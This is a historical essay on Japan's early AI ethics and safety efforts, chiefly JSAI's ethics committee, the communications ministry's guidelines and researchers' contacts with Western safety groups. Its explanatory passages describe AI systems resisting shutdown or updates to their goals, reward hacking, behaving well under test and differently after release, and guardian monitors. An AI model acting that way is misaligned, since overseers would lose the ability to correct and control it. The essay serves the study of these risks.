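| Yamakawa: make AGI resemble the brain | Value alignment | The machine should share human values | A choice between good and bad human values |

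## Ethics codes and government guidelines

JSAI took up AI ethics partly because of the January 2014 cover of its journal, which showed a robot in the form of a young woman holding a broom, with a cable running from its back. Critics objected that the picture presented housework as women's work. Matsuo, who was editing the journal at the time, soon chaired JSAI's new ethics committee.

The dispute, which was unrelated to superintelligence, taught AI researchers that the public would judge them by the future they seemed to imagine, even if they had built none of it. The committee's later documents hardly mention the issue. Its 2016 draft code listed sex among the grounds on which researchers must not discriminate, but the 2017 version dropped the list.

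### When the committee began

JSAI founded its ethics committee in 2014, according to Matsuo (2017) in the official statement on the 2017 guidelines. JSAI's report on the committee's first public session, *第3回 人工知能学会 倫理委員会* ("Third meeting of JSAI's ethics committee", 2016), agrees and mentions two earlier meetings. Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that JSAI's ethics initiative dated from May 2015, but he was probably thinking of the 2015 convention, which opened on 30 May and included the public session.

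There are also two accounts of why JSAI set up the committee. A comment submitted for the 2017 session traced the committee to the cover dispute and asked for a clear position on freedom of expression. Matsuo said the committee began under JSAI's president, Hitoshi Matsubara, as public attention to AI was growing. Both can be true, since the dispute was an example of that attention.

Matsuo's slides *人工知能学会倫理委員会とは* ("What is JSAI's ethics committee?", 2016) list the committee's nine members as of June 2016. Besides computer scientists, they included Ema, the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase, the science writer Katsue Nagakura, and Makoto Shiono of a management consultancy. Yamakawa was not on the list, though he spoke at the public sessions of 2015 and 2017.

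### The public session of 2015

The session on 1 June 2015 filled the lecture hall. Matsuo asked the panel whether AI would create or destroy jobs, whether to regulate it, and what mattered most for an ethics committee.

The panel mostly agreed that the mix of jobs would change but that work would not disappear. Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University expected demand for all-round university professors to collapse, and suggested that teaching AI about human society might become a profession.

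Views on regulating AI differed. Matsubara and Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics thought that AI should not or could not be regulated. Yamakawa wanted some regulation of its use. Hiromitsu Hattori of Ritsumeikan University favoured rules wherever a risk was visible. Shiono warned that regulators have interests of their own and might use AI while forbidding it to everyone else.

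Takeda came closest to the AGI researchers' concerns. According to JSAI, he expected no AI to design itself for about 20 years. Until then, every AI would have a human designer, so he thought the committee should concentrate on the designer's ethics. He added that artificial things may do harm because they have not gone through natural selection. His argument explains why the committee later wrote a code for researchers. It also implies that the code would no longer be enough once AI could design itself.

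### A code for researchers first

The committee had tried to discuss the ethics of AI directly, but its members could not agree on what AI was. They decided to start with the ethics of researchers.

JSAI was also in a hurry, and a researchers' code was one way to speak before others did. Matsuo's slides describe a fear that someone outside the field would issue "three laws of AI" without much thought, and that politicians or marketing departments would use them.

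The philosopher Shun Tutiya defended this order at the public session on 6 June 2016, in the slides *「人工知能の倫理」?* ("'The ethics of AI'?", 2016). He argued that AI researchers should not yet speak about the ethics of AI, because they had not decided what responsibility they had to society for the results of their own work. He added that they were only one part of a society that contains AI. A professional code, in his view, would work like the Hippocratic oath and let them declare that they were not a cult. He also advised them not to promise what they could not do.

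The committee's draft, *人工知能研究者の倫理綱領(案)* ("Draft code of ethics for AI researchers", 2016), had ten articles. Its preamble states that because AI is general and potentially autonomous, it may affect humanity in areas its developers cannot foresee, and that their work may do harm whether or not they intend it. These concerns are similar to those of Ichisugi and Yamakawa.

JSAI posted the draft online on 7 June 2016 and its replies to the audience's comments on 30 June. The committee revised the text in December, and the board approved it in February 2017, after rejecting it once. The approved version, *人工知能学会 倫理指針* ("JSAI ethical guidelines", 2017), has nine articles. The table shows the changes that matter most for long-term safety.

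| Subject | Draft, June 2016 | Guidelines, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Generality and autonomy may have effects nobody foresaw or intended | Abuse and misuse |
| Threats to human safety | Researchers must remove them | Members strive to remove them |
| Control | No article | Members pay attention to safety and controllability |
| Potential dangers of one's own work | Researchers must warn society | Members must warn society |
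| Unintended harm to others | Researchers should repair or reduce the damage | No article |
| Duties of AI itself | Systems containing AI respect privacy | Article 9 |

In 2017, Takeda explained that "should" had been softened to "strive to" during the board's discussions so that the guidelines would not create obligations. Matsuo also made clear that they would not restrict anyone's research. His official statement says that JSAI had no immediate plan to check papers or projects against them.

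The revision was the first version to mention controllability, and it kept the word "must" in the duty to warn society. But it removed from the preamble the idea that a general, autonomous machine might do harm without anyone intending it, so the final preamble implies that the danger comes from bad users.

### What article 9 would require of a machine

Under article 9, an AI must be able to follow the guidelines just as JSAI's members do if it is to become a member of society or something close to one. (The official English version omits "be able to".) Matsuo described the rule as recursive, because a high-level AI that people build must follow the guidelines, and so must any AI that it builds.

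Good's intelligence explosion is such a chain of machines building machines, so article 9 at least covers the right case, but it would be hard to satisfy. If each generation passed the rules on correctly 95 percent of the time (an invented figure), the chance of the rules surviving 20 generations would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

Most of the articles would be demanding but sensible rules for a general research assistant. Article 5 would require it to keep any AI it built safe and controllable. Article 6 would forbid false claims and require it to explain the limits of its work. Article 7 would require it to warn society about potential dangers in whatever it developed. An assistant that reliably followed these rules would satisfy much of what people now mean by alignment.

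Article 8, which requires members to work ceaselessly at improving their abilities, is poorly suited to machines. A human member can do this by reading papers, but a program might do it by rewriting itself, which Ichisugi had called a source of serious danger. The committee surely did not intend this, but it follows from applying to software a code written for people.

The articles can also conflict. If the assistant is working on a vaccine when its operators decide to switch it off, it could interpret article 1, on removing threats to human safety, as a reason to keep working, while article 5 favours letting them stop it. Matsuo compared article 9 with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but Asimov ranked his laws to settle conflicts between them. JSAI did not rank its articles, and one comment in 2017 asked how the committee had chosen their order.

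The biggest gap is in the condition at the start of article 9, which makes the article more about admission than safety. An AI has to meet the standard only to become a member of society, so a company could run a very capable program as a tool, never propose it for membership, and comply fully.

Matsuo wrote that the committee included article 9 to provoke questions, such as what it means to be a member of society. He thought the idea of AI as a member of society came easily in Japan, where people had grown up with *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*, and pointed out that the European Union was discussing legal personhood for robots.

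### The public session of 2017

The committee defended the guidelines at a public debate on 24 May 2017, where about half the audience were not JSAI members. The main critic was Danit Gal, from the ethics initiative of the engineering association IEEE. The society's detailed record of the debate is *公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会* ("Public debate: JSAI's ethics committee", 2017).

Gal liked much of the text and called it revolutionary to hold researchers and their technology to the same high standard, but she had three objections to article 9. First, people do not understand their own intelligence, so it was unclear how they could build a machine that matches it, or whether they should. Second, the article might expect too much of AI, because people write the algorithms and supply the data, and no machine could yet bear responsibility for its decisions. Third, the committee had not decided whether AI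 was to be an equal, a servant or a superior.

The committee members gave quite different replies:

- Matsuo said that he wanted readers to wonder whether an AI could follow the guidelines at all.
- Nishida, who had pushed for the article, had a practical reason. AI would soon make decisions about people's lives and property, in driving and in trading, and all of society's experience with rules concerns dealings between people. Giving AI a social or legal position would make that experience usable.
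- Hase said that nobody could yet define a standard more ethical than the human one. If AI became more ethical than people, the committee might rewrite the article.
- Koichi Hori of the University of Tokyo said that the committee took no position on whether AI was equal to people, because society as a whole should decide.

These replies did not answer Gal's point about responsibility. She said that if an AI is a member of society, it must have duties and be answerable for them, and that the guidelines do not explain how. Hase later conceded part of this, saying that an AI unable to explain itself could hardly become a member. Nishida, by contrast, said that an AI partner should have freedom of expression, since it might have better ideas than people do.

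Gal also asked the engineers whether they should build something just because they can. Yamakawa gave the most technical answer and tied article 9 to the control problem. He saw no need to stress harm from generality alone, because AI was becoming general gradually. He was more worried about autonomy. A subordinate who thinks independently is more useful than one who waits for orders, but may also do things the boss never asked for. Reinforcement learning can turn a means into an end, much as a child comes to value money. An AI could therefore form new goals even if people had designed its original goal.

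In his 2015 interview with Dentsu-ho, Yamakawa had described this problem without offering a remedy. He now proposed kill switches at several levels, ways to detect dangerous subgoals, and research on preventing such subgoals from forming. He said this research leads back to article 9 and the question of how to give an AI ethics like a person's. He had outlined a research programme but had no method yet. Still, he took article 9 more seriously as a safety measure than its drafters did.

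Hattori, Takeda and Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications answered Gal more directly, saying in effect that engineers would build whatever they could. Takeda admitted that nobody knows whether an invention will improve things, and suggested that researchers might one day have to assess the risks of what they make. Yamakawa thought AI development was practically impossible to stop because its profits pay for more of it. Nobody on the panel described a machine that AI researchers should refuse to build, which is a serious omission for an ethics committee. Ema's 2015 proposals had a similar omission, as they included no rule for when to stop.

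Members of the public also pointed out that the guidelines ignored technology with both civilian and military uses, and that the committee needed lawyers and ethicists. Shiono said that Japan had almost no discussion of autonomous weapons. Matsuo ended by saying he hoped to take up security and autonomy next.

### Lawyers, economists and philosophers

Other groups already included some of the people the committee lacked. Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR), which Ema had co-founded in the year of the cover dispute, brought AI researchers together with specialists in ethics, law and the social study of science. Takahashi of WBAI and the economist Tomohiro Inoue started the AI Society study group, which discussed AI from the perspectives of philosophy, economics, law, politics and sociology. Both groups overlapped with the AGI community but started from different concerns. AIR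 focused on how researchers and the public could talk to each other, while Inoue was interested in an economy in which AGI had replaced labour.

Ema and Nagakura also ran workshops on IEEE's ethics document, which more than 150 people around the world had helped write. The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's record of the workshops, *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* ("Comments from participants", 2017), covers 44 participants.

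The state funded such research through the Human-Information Technology Ecosystem (HITE) programme. HITE's head, Jiro Kokuryo of Keio University, warned in the programme's January 2018 booklet against exaggerating AI's power, but wrote that the fear of losing control of opaque systems was not groundless.

Several HITE projects worked on the question of responsibility that Gal had raised. Tatsuhiko Inatani, a criminal lawyer at Kyoto University, explained that the question is hard because modern criminal law assumes that whoever could have controlled a danger should answer for it, but nobody fully controls a machine that keeps learning. The philosopher Kazuya Matsuura looked for older models of responsibility. In ancient Greece and Rome, for example, a master could be blamed for a slave's crime if he had supervised the slave poorly. A robotics project under Minoru Asada of Osaka University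 planned to distinguish three levels of autonomy, according to whether a system has a purpose and can rewrite it, and to fit legal treatment to each level. It also planned a mock trial involving an android.

Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii of the University of Tokyo led a project much closer to technical safety. Many human activities follow a power law, in which a few items are very common and most are rare, as with words in a text. Tanaka-Ishii expected a trading program built only to make a profit to repeat the same behaviour and so depart from this pattern. A monitor that detected the departure might stop the program before a crash, though the proposal was untested. She said that the law, as amended in 2017, mainly required firms to keep logs, which help only after a crash.

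### The communications ministry's eight principles

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications began studying AI in 2015, and in April 2016 Japan presented eight principles for AI development to the G7 countries' ministers for information technology. The principles were transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. A new ministry conference then began turning them into guidelines. (The Cabinet Office had a separate panel, which reported in March 2017 and, according to JSAI, concentrated on the public's anxieties.)

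Controllability was the principle closest to the AGI researchers' concern. In the 2016 version, developers were to ensure that humans could control networked AI systems. This was a strong demand because nobody knew how to guarantee control over a machine that changes as it learns.

Hori, who sat on both JSAI's ethics committee and the ministry's conference, presented his doubts to the conference on 31 October 2016 in *「ＡＩ研究開発ガイドライン」へむけて* ("Towards AI research and development guidelines", 2016). He asked who was supposed to follow the guidelines, when and how, and whether they still made sense when giant American companies were already far ahead. In an attached essay, he argued that citizens, not governments, should decide on AI ethics. He wrote that he could tell the conference that it was meaningless, "but I am not so brave."

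His first doubt was hard to answer, because a Japanese ministry could not tell Google how to build its systems. Kokuryo later said that such guidelines are also difficult to write because nobody can fully foresee how the technology, the society that receives it or people's values will change.

Hori still thought good guidelines might help. If people preferred AI that followed them, manufacturers would profit by complying. He proposed transparency, accountability and traceability, and called controllability the most important. As an engineer, he found it hard to believe that any engineer could accept an uncontrollable machine. But AI differs from older machines because it can change itself and because many AI systems in one network may interact unpredictably. He cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the need for control.

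Hori's slides define an AI as controllable if people can control its actions and change its evaluation function, the measure by which it judges results. Being able to change the evaluation function is a more demanding requirement than having a stop button. Suppose a delivery robot scores one point per parcel and would deliver 100 a day. Its owner wants to change the scoring so that it drives more carefully, which would reduce its deliveries to 70. Under its current scoring, the robot would earn 30 fewer points a day after the change. If it can plan far enough ahead, it has a reason to avoid the update, just as Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to avoid being switched off.

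Hori raised a related difficulty, asking whether the singularity is not, by definition, the point at which control fails. He concluded that people should do whatever they could to avoid reaching it, and proposed "guardian AI", systems that watch other AIs and keep them from causing undesirable results. He compared these systems to antivirus software and wanted each person to have one adjusted to their own wishes.

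The comparison helps with ordinary faults and misuse, which a guardian could catch without being especially clever. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because a guardian much weaker than the system it watches may miss what that system is doing, and an equally strong one needs a guardian itself. Hori also wanted to keep the technology as open as possible so that abuse would become predictable, but nobody can recall copies once they are public.

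### What the ministry's final text kept

The conference finished its nonbinding draft guidelines in July 2017 and offered them for international discussion. It kept all eight principles and added a ninth, collaboration, which concerns whether AI systems can connect and work with one another.

The wording on control weakened, much as JSAI's had. Developers no longer had to ensure controllability, only pay attention to it. The accompanying explanation was more practical than anything in JSAI's guidelines. It encouraged developers to test a system in a closed laboratory or other isolated environment before release, and to consider whether people or other trustworthy AI systems could monitor it, shut it down, repair it or disconnect it from the network. These measures include close counterparts to Hori's guardian AI and Yamakawa's network kill switch.

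The ministry's text therefore kept more of the AGI researchers' practical safeguards than JSAI's did, although only JSAI raised the question of what ethics a machine should have. But the ministry treated loss of control much like other technical faults, which a developer can find by testing and correct by switching the system off. Ichisugi feared that a machine could disable its own safeguards. Such a machine might also behave well in the laboratory and differently after release, and the guidelines did not give developers a way to detect this.

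## First contacts with English-language AI safety research

Ichisugi, Yamakawa and Hori all worried about dangers that English-language writers had already described. They may have read about these dangers or thought of them independently. Reference lists, translation dates and records of meetings help show which, although people often read books they never cite.

### What Japanese papers cited up to 2015

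Yamakawa, the future chair of SIG-AGI, attended the Oxford meetings of December 2012. He also answered a survey on when AGI would arrive, run by Bostrom and others at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He told the Future of Life Institute that he answered it around 2011 or 2012 and that his estimate was 2023. He therefore knew of leading researchers on AI risk before the reading group existed.

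Little of this shows in the papers. Arakawa and colleagues, who included Yamakawa, cited 37 works in their 2014 survey, none of them mainly about risk. Four of the people they cited, Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, also wrote about the dangers of AI. The survey cites Sandberg and Bostrom for a forecast that whole brain emulation would be possible by about the middle of the century, and Armstrong and Sotala for the finding that experts always seem to expect AGI a few decades ahead. Since the three authors were already reading these people, they probably left risk out because they considered it a separate subject, not because they couldn't find anything on it.

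Ichisugi cited five works in his 2014 paper. The only one on safety was an article by Mukaidono on inherent safety, from a Japanese journal about inspection technology.

The two special features on the singularity are harder to judge. The 2013 feature included a contributor from Singularity University and Yamakawa's report from Oxford, so its readers could learn that English-language researchers were studying the consequences of AGI. In the 2015 feature, the best sign of contact is Matsuda's *Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence* (2014), which, according to its abstract, classifies superintelligence. Bostrom's book, published about five months earlier, divides superintelligence into faster minds, large numbers of minds working together, and minds that are better in kind. Matsuda may well have read it, but the abstract isn't enough to prove this.

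The SIG-AGI workshops provide even less evidence of contact. At the first one, Sakurai wrote of a "race with machines", which sounds like *Race Against the Machine*, an American book about jobs. Ema discussed risk communication, and 栗田 (2015) discussed patents in *AGIは知財法の保護対象に収まるか?* ("Does AGI fit within what intellectual property law protects?"). None of these three abstracts mentions English-language work on AI safety, and neither do the eleven in JSAI's *第6回汎用人工知能研究会* (2017), the record of the sixth workshop, but abstracts rarely cite anything.

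### Translations

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in Japanese in 2007, under a title that means "The birth of the posthuman". *Our Final Invention*, a warning about AI by the American television producer James Barrat, followed in 2015. Nikkei published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Japanese only in November 2017, according to the National Diet Library's catalogue.

A reader who depended on translations could therefore read the optimistic case for the singularity eight years before Barrat's warning and ten years before Bostrom's full argument. This delay probably helped focus public debate in Japan more on the year 2045 than on control. It mattered less for the researchers, who could read English.

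Three people then at the University of Tokyo and Hitotsubashi University helped the Japanese think tank NIRA with translation and analysis for its July 2016 study of the *Edge* essays on AI. The essayists included Stuart Russell, Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, so NIRA had access to some of the main English-language arguments more than a year before Bostrom's book was translated.

### The ethics committee's 2016 article

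In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Matsuo, Nishida et al., 2016), the nine members of JSAI's ethics committee gave the first detailed Japanese account of this research to come from the circle around the AGI group. The paper sets out what they called the committee's more or less agreed opinion. Six of its 26 references are English-language works on the dangers or safety of AI, four of them from 2015 or 2016. Only Matsuo had also helped to found the whole brain architecture study group, so most of the people who brought this literature into JSAI's journal were not the ones trying to build AGI.

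They named the Future of Life Institute, which Elon Musk supported; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded; OpenAI; and Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They noted that Yudkowsky was famous for "Friendly AI" but did not explain what it was.

They explained other ideas in more detail. They wrote that Kurzweil, Bostrom and Barrat all feared an intelligence that modifies itself and develops beyond human control. They also summarised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which traces accidents to three causes. For a cleaning robot, these could work as follows:

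- The designer gives the robot the wrong goal. It may knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, or cover its own camera because it earns points for seeing no dirt.
- The designer knows the right goal, but checking the results is expensive. If the owner can inspect the room only once a week, the robot has to guess what the owner wants on the other days.
- The goal is right, but the robot has too little experience. It may push a wet mop into a power socket to see what happens, or use habits from a quiet office in a busy factory.

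In a footnote, Matsuo and his co-authors connected the wrong-goal problem to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine that turns even people into paperclips because its only goal is to make more paperclips.

They also described work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on machines that do not learn to avoid interruption, which newspapers had reported as an emergency stop button for AI. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for each box it carries in from outside and 6 for each box it sorts indoors. Its owner stops it on half its trips outside because of rain, so a trip outside earns only 5 points on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody stops it. Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if the interruptions would not happen again, so that it would still value a trip at 10 points and have no reason to avoid being stopped.

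Finally, they reported on the Future of Life Institute's open letter on making AI robust and beneficial, which more than 8,000 people had signed, and its four research areas. Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validity concerns whether a system that does so also avoids unwanted effects. Security concerns resisting attack, and control concerns whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

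The committee passed these ideas on without fully accepting the worry behind them. Most of its experts rejected the idea that AI itself posed a risk, because nobody knew how to build a machine that keeps improving itself. Matsuo and colleagues also quoted researchers who were tired of the subject. They translated the title of Toby Walsh's talk "The singularity may never be near" as the much stronger claim that the singularity will never come. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had said that people confuse intelligence with drives that humans evolved, such as the wish to survive.

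Matsuo and his co-authors did not mention Omohundro's argument that a machine can have a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no wish to survive. Their readers therefore learned that a robot might come to avoid interruptions, but not why machines with many different goals might do so. Still, the committee found the papers by Amodei and Orseau convincing. These papers were about faults in learning systems that engineers already knew how to build, and the committee wrote that even experts would agree such accidents could happen.

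The government read some of the same material. The Cabinet Office put the article on its website as a reference document, and its list of overseas work gives one-line descriptions of the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI. A report for the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications on AI law and ethics abroad suggested that Japan could learn from American and European efforts to prevent clashes between technology and society.

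The English terms came later. In September 2016, the committee's article used the English word "control", spelled in Japanese script, for one of the four research areas. Hori cited Bostrom on the need for control a month later. In April 2017, Yamakawa spoke of "value alignment" and attributed the term to the Future of Life Institute and others. These are early uses in print by people close to the AGI group, but the terms may have appeared earlier in a talk or a blog post.

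### The meetings of early 2017

Matsuo attended the Future of Life Institute's conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. In March he gave the opening keynote at a conference on AI for social good at Waseda University in Tokyo, according to the agenda of Digital Asia Hub's *AI in Asia* (2017). A week later Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, CSER and the Future of Life Institute, spoke at the communications ministry's AI forum. The forum's programme gives the dates as 13 and 14 March, though Yamakawa remembered them as 14 and 15 March.

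In August, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University presented a paper on machine morality in the "Safety and Philosophy" session of the tenth AGI conference. The conference programme lists it next to a paper co-written by Marcus Hutter on the "off-switch game", a mathematical model of whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

Suppose the robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 points or −6 points to its owner. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth nothing. The owner knows whether the action would help, so if the robot waits, the owner will allow a good action and stop a bad one. Waiting is worth 5 points on average, which gives the robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. This works only while the robot is unsure what its owner wants and trusts the owner to know better. A robot like the one Ichisugi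 proposed, which simply gets a reward for good service, does not have that uncertainty.

SIG-AGI also held an informal meeting with Hutter in 2017, which Arakawa lists in *AGI in Japan, 2017*. The group had been interested in AIXI, Hutter's model of a perfectly general agent, since the 2014 journal issue. At the sixth workshop, Akiko Aizawa presented AIXI as a way to understand general intelligence, not as a model of a dangerous agent. Hutter could have told the group about the off-switch work, but Arakawa doesn't say what they discussed.

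### Araya and the General AI Challenge

Araya, a Tokyo company founded in December 2013 to work on artificial consciousness, became another link with researchers abroad. It was the Japanese coordinator of the General AI Challenge, according to GoodAI's *Team, partners and supporters*. GoodAI, a Czech company, had promised 5 million dollars in prizes over several years for work towards human-level AI. Dwango's laboratory also helped with the challenge.

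The Challenge began with a six-month round on gradual learning, in which a program has to use what it learned in earlier tasks to learn later ones faster. Global Brain (2017), an investor in Araya, announced 50,000 dollars in prizes, including 15,000 for the program that did best in a test and 10,000 for the best idea. Araya's head, Ryota Kanai, hoped the work would help explain consciousness. Nobody won, but GoodAI's founder reported that the top four efforts shared 7,000 dollars (Rosa, 2017, *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*).

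This round was about making AI more capable rather than safer. The second round was about how to avoid a dangerous race to build AGI, and Yamakawa attended a workshop with safety researchers that October as part of the preparations for it.

### AI and Society, and Beneficial AI Tokyo

The largest meeting of Japanese and foreign researchers on these subjects was the AI and Society symposium, on 10 and 11 October 2017. The University of Tokyo's Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center hosted it at Toranomon Hills, and 560 people came. Kanai, one of the main organisers, reported on it to the communications ministry in the slides *AI and SocietyとBeneficial AI Tokyoのご報告* ("Report on AI and Society and Beneficial AI Tokyo"). He wrote that groups such as the Future of Life Institute were already agreeing on principles for AI at meetings like Asilomar, and that Japanese work needed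 to be connected to theirs.

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave an overview of safety problems and her team's recent papers. Francesca Rossi of IBM discussed value alignment. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the University of Tokyo argued in the same session that AI would inevitably cause unemployment and that people would need AI to solve the problem. In *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, Krakovna (2017) wrote that Japanese researchers seemed more willing than Western ones to discuss human-level AI and consciousness, and that most were more interested in near-term ethics, though also curious about long-term problems. This was her impression after a week's visit, but it fits the workshop papers, which discuss AGI freely and say little about controlling it.

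A smaller meeting, Beneficial AI Tokyo, followed on 12 October. Kanai counted 90 participants, while CSER's *AI & Society Symposium* (2017) reports about 100, more than half of them from Japan and nearby countries. Participants could repeat what they heard but not identify the speakers. The organisers were the university's centre, Araya, CSER and its sister organisation in Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

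Several members of JSAI's ethics committee had prominent parts in *Beneficial AI Tokyo*, according to the programme on the University of Tokyo's page for the event. Ema moderated a panel of nonprofit and academic groups, on which Takeda spoke for JSAI alongside Krakovna and CSER's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Matsuo joined speakers from Google, Microsoft Japan and the online retailer Rakuten on a company panel moderated by Tallinn. Nishida took part in the closing panel. Neither Yamakawa nor Ichisugi is listed as a speaker, though either could have been in the audience. In the afternoon, the participants split into groups on 13 themes, including technical safety, which covered how to align AI with human values, and how to avoid an arms race.

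The participants endorsed a short declaration, which the organisers then opened for signatures. The text on the University of Tokyo's *The Tokyo Statement* page calls for cooperation instead of competition, for AI that is "demonstrably safe, reliable and robust", and for developers to build AI "in alignment with the values of the communities in which it will be deployed".

That wording differs from the usual English-language aim of aligning AI with *human* values. It gives countries outside the West more say, which was a purpose of the meeting. It also partly addresses Matsuda's fear that foreigners would decide what a machine values. But it doesn't help when two communities disagree or when a community wants something harmful. The statement does not mention AGI, superintelligence or human control, and it commits nobody to any particular action.

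### The race workshop

On 13 October GoodAI held a workshop for 14 people at Araya's office. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership list Yamakawa, Ema and Kanai among the participants, along with Tallinn, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three other researchers from abroad who had spoken at or helped organise the week's meetings. The group discussed the dangers that developers racing to build AGI might neglect safety to finish first, and that a few winners might keep the benefits.

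Among other things, they concluded that coming second has to be acceptable. In an example with invented numbers, two companies race for a prize worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If both test carefully, each has an even chance of winning, so testing is worth 50. A company that skips testing has a 10 percent chance of an accident that leaves everyone with nothing, and otherwise an 80 percent chance of winning. Skipping the tests is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, so the company skips them. If second place is worth 80, skipping the tests is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80) = 86.4 and testing carefully is worth 90, so the company tests.

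The workshop's report uses the British Empire as an example of what a technological lead can bring. Hiroguchi had used Britain's rule over India to argue that Japan must hurry to reach the singularity, whereas Rosa and colleagues wanted to prevent any single winner from taking everything. Like Ichisugi and the ethics committee, they also thought that people were at that time a greater danger than AI itself.

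### Which ideas came from abroad

Japanese writers acknowledged that several of their ideas came from abroad. Yamakawa credited Omohundro for the example of a chess-playing AI that copies itself, and Hori cited Bostrom on control. In October 2016 Yamakawa credited Goertzel with proposing the concept of AGI around 2006. The term "value alignment" also came from abroad.

Inherent safety is the idea most likely to have arisen independently of English-language research. Ichisugi took it from Japanese machine engineering and published it before Bostrom's book came out. Bostrom's "stunting" is similar, but the idea behind both is simple enough that two people could have had it separately.

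Ichisugi's treatment of self-preservation also looks independent, partly because he did not mention that even a robot with no aversion to damage might resist being switched off. Someone who had absorbed Omohundro's argument would probably have added this.

Yamakawa said that in the late 1990s he thought of machines that improve themselves, an idea he called "creative intelligence", and that he discovered only in the late 2000s that "someone else has already thought of this quite some time ago". His account is plausible, and he told a similar story about reinforcement learning, where he took about two years to hear of Q-learning. But he was recalling events from 20 years earlier. Good had published the idea long before the late 1990s, so Yamakawa at most rediscovered it. The Japanese public learned of it mainly through Kurzweil.

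His argument about existential risk seems to combine foreign ideas with some that may be his own. The term "existential risk" was plainly foreign, since he told his interviewers that a literal Japanese translation might not convey its meaning. He connected his picture of people with bombs in a small room to a warning from Stephen Hawking, but did not credit anyone for the picture itself or for the calculation of humanity's half-life.

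It is harder to trace the origin of Matsuda's idea that an AI would get its values from whoever raised it. He proposed it before Russell used the term "value alignment", and the worry about the "Japanese spirit" was surely his own. But he had read English-language writers on the singularity, and Yudkowsky had been asking since 2001 what goals to give an AI.

Some similarities between the Japanese and English-language discussions can be explained without contact between researchers. Asimov's robot stories and the *Terminator* films were familiar in both languages, so people could get the idea of robot laws or rebellious machines from the same fiction. Other ideas came from abroad but not from AI safety research. Ema took hers from American and European work on the social effects of science, which is one reason her proposals were about public discussion rather than the design of machines.

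Few Japanese ideas could reach English-speaking AI safety researchers, because most of the papers were in Japanese. Ichisugi's paper has a three-sentence English abstract, which mentions risks and regulation but not inherent safety.
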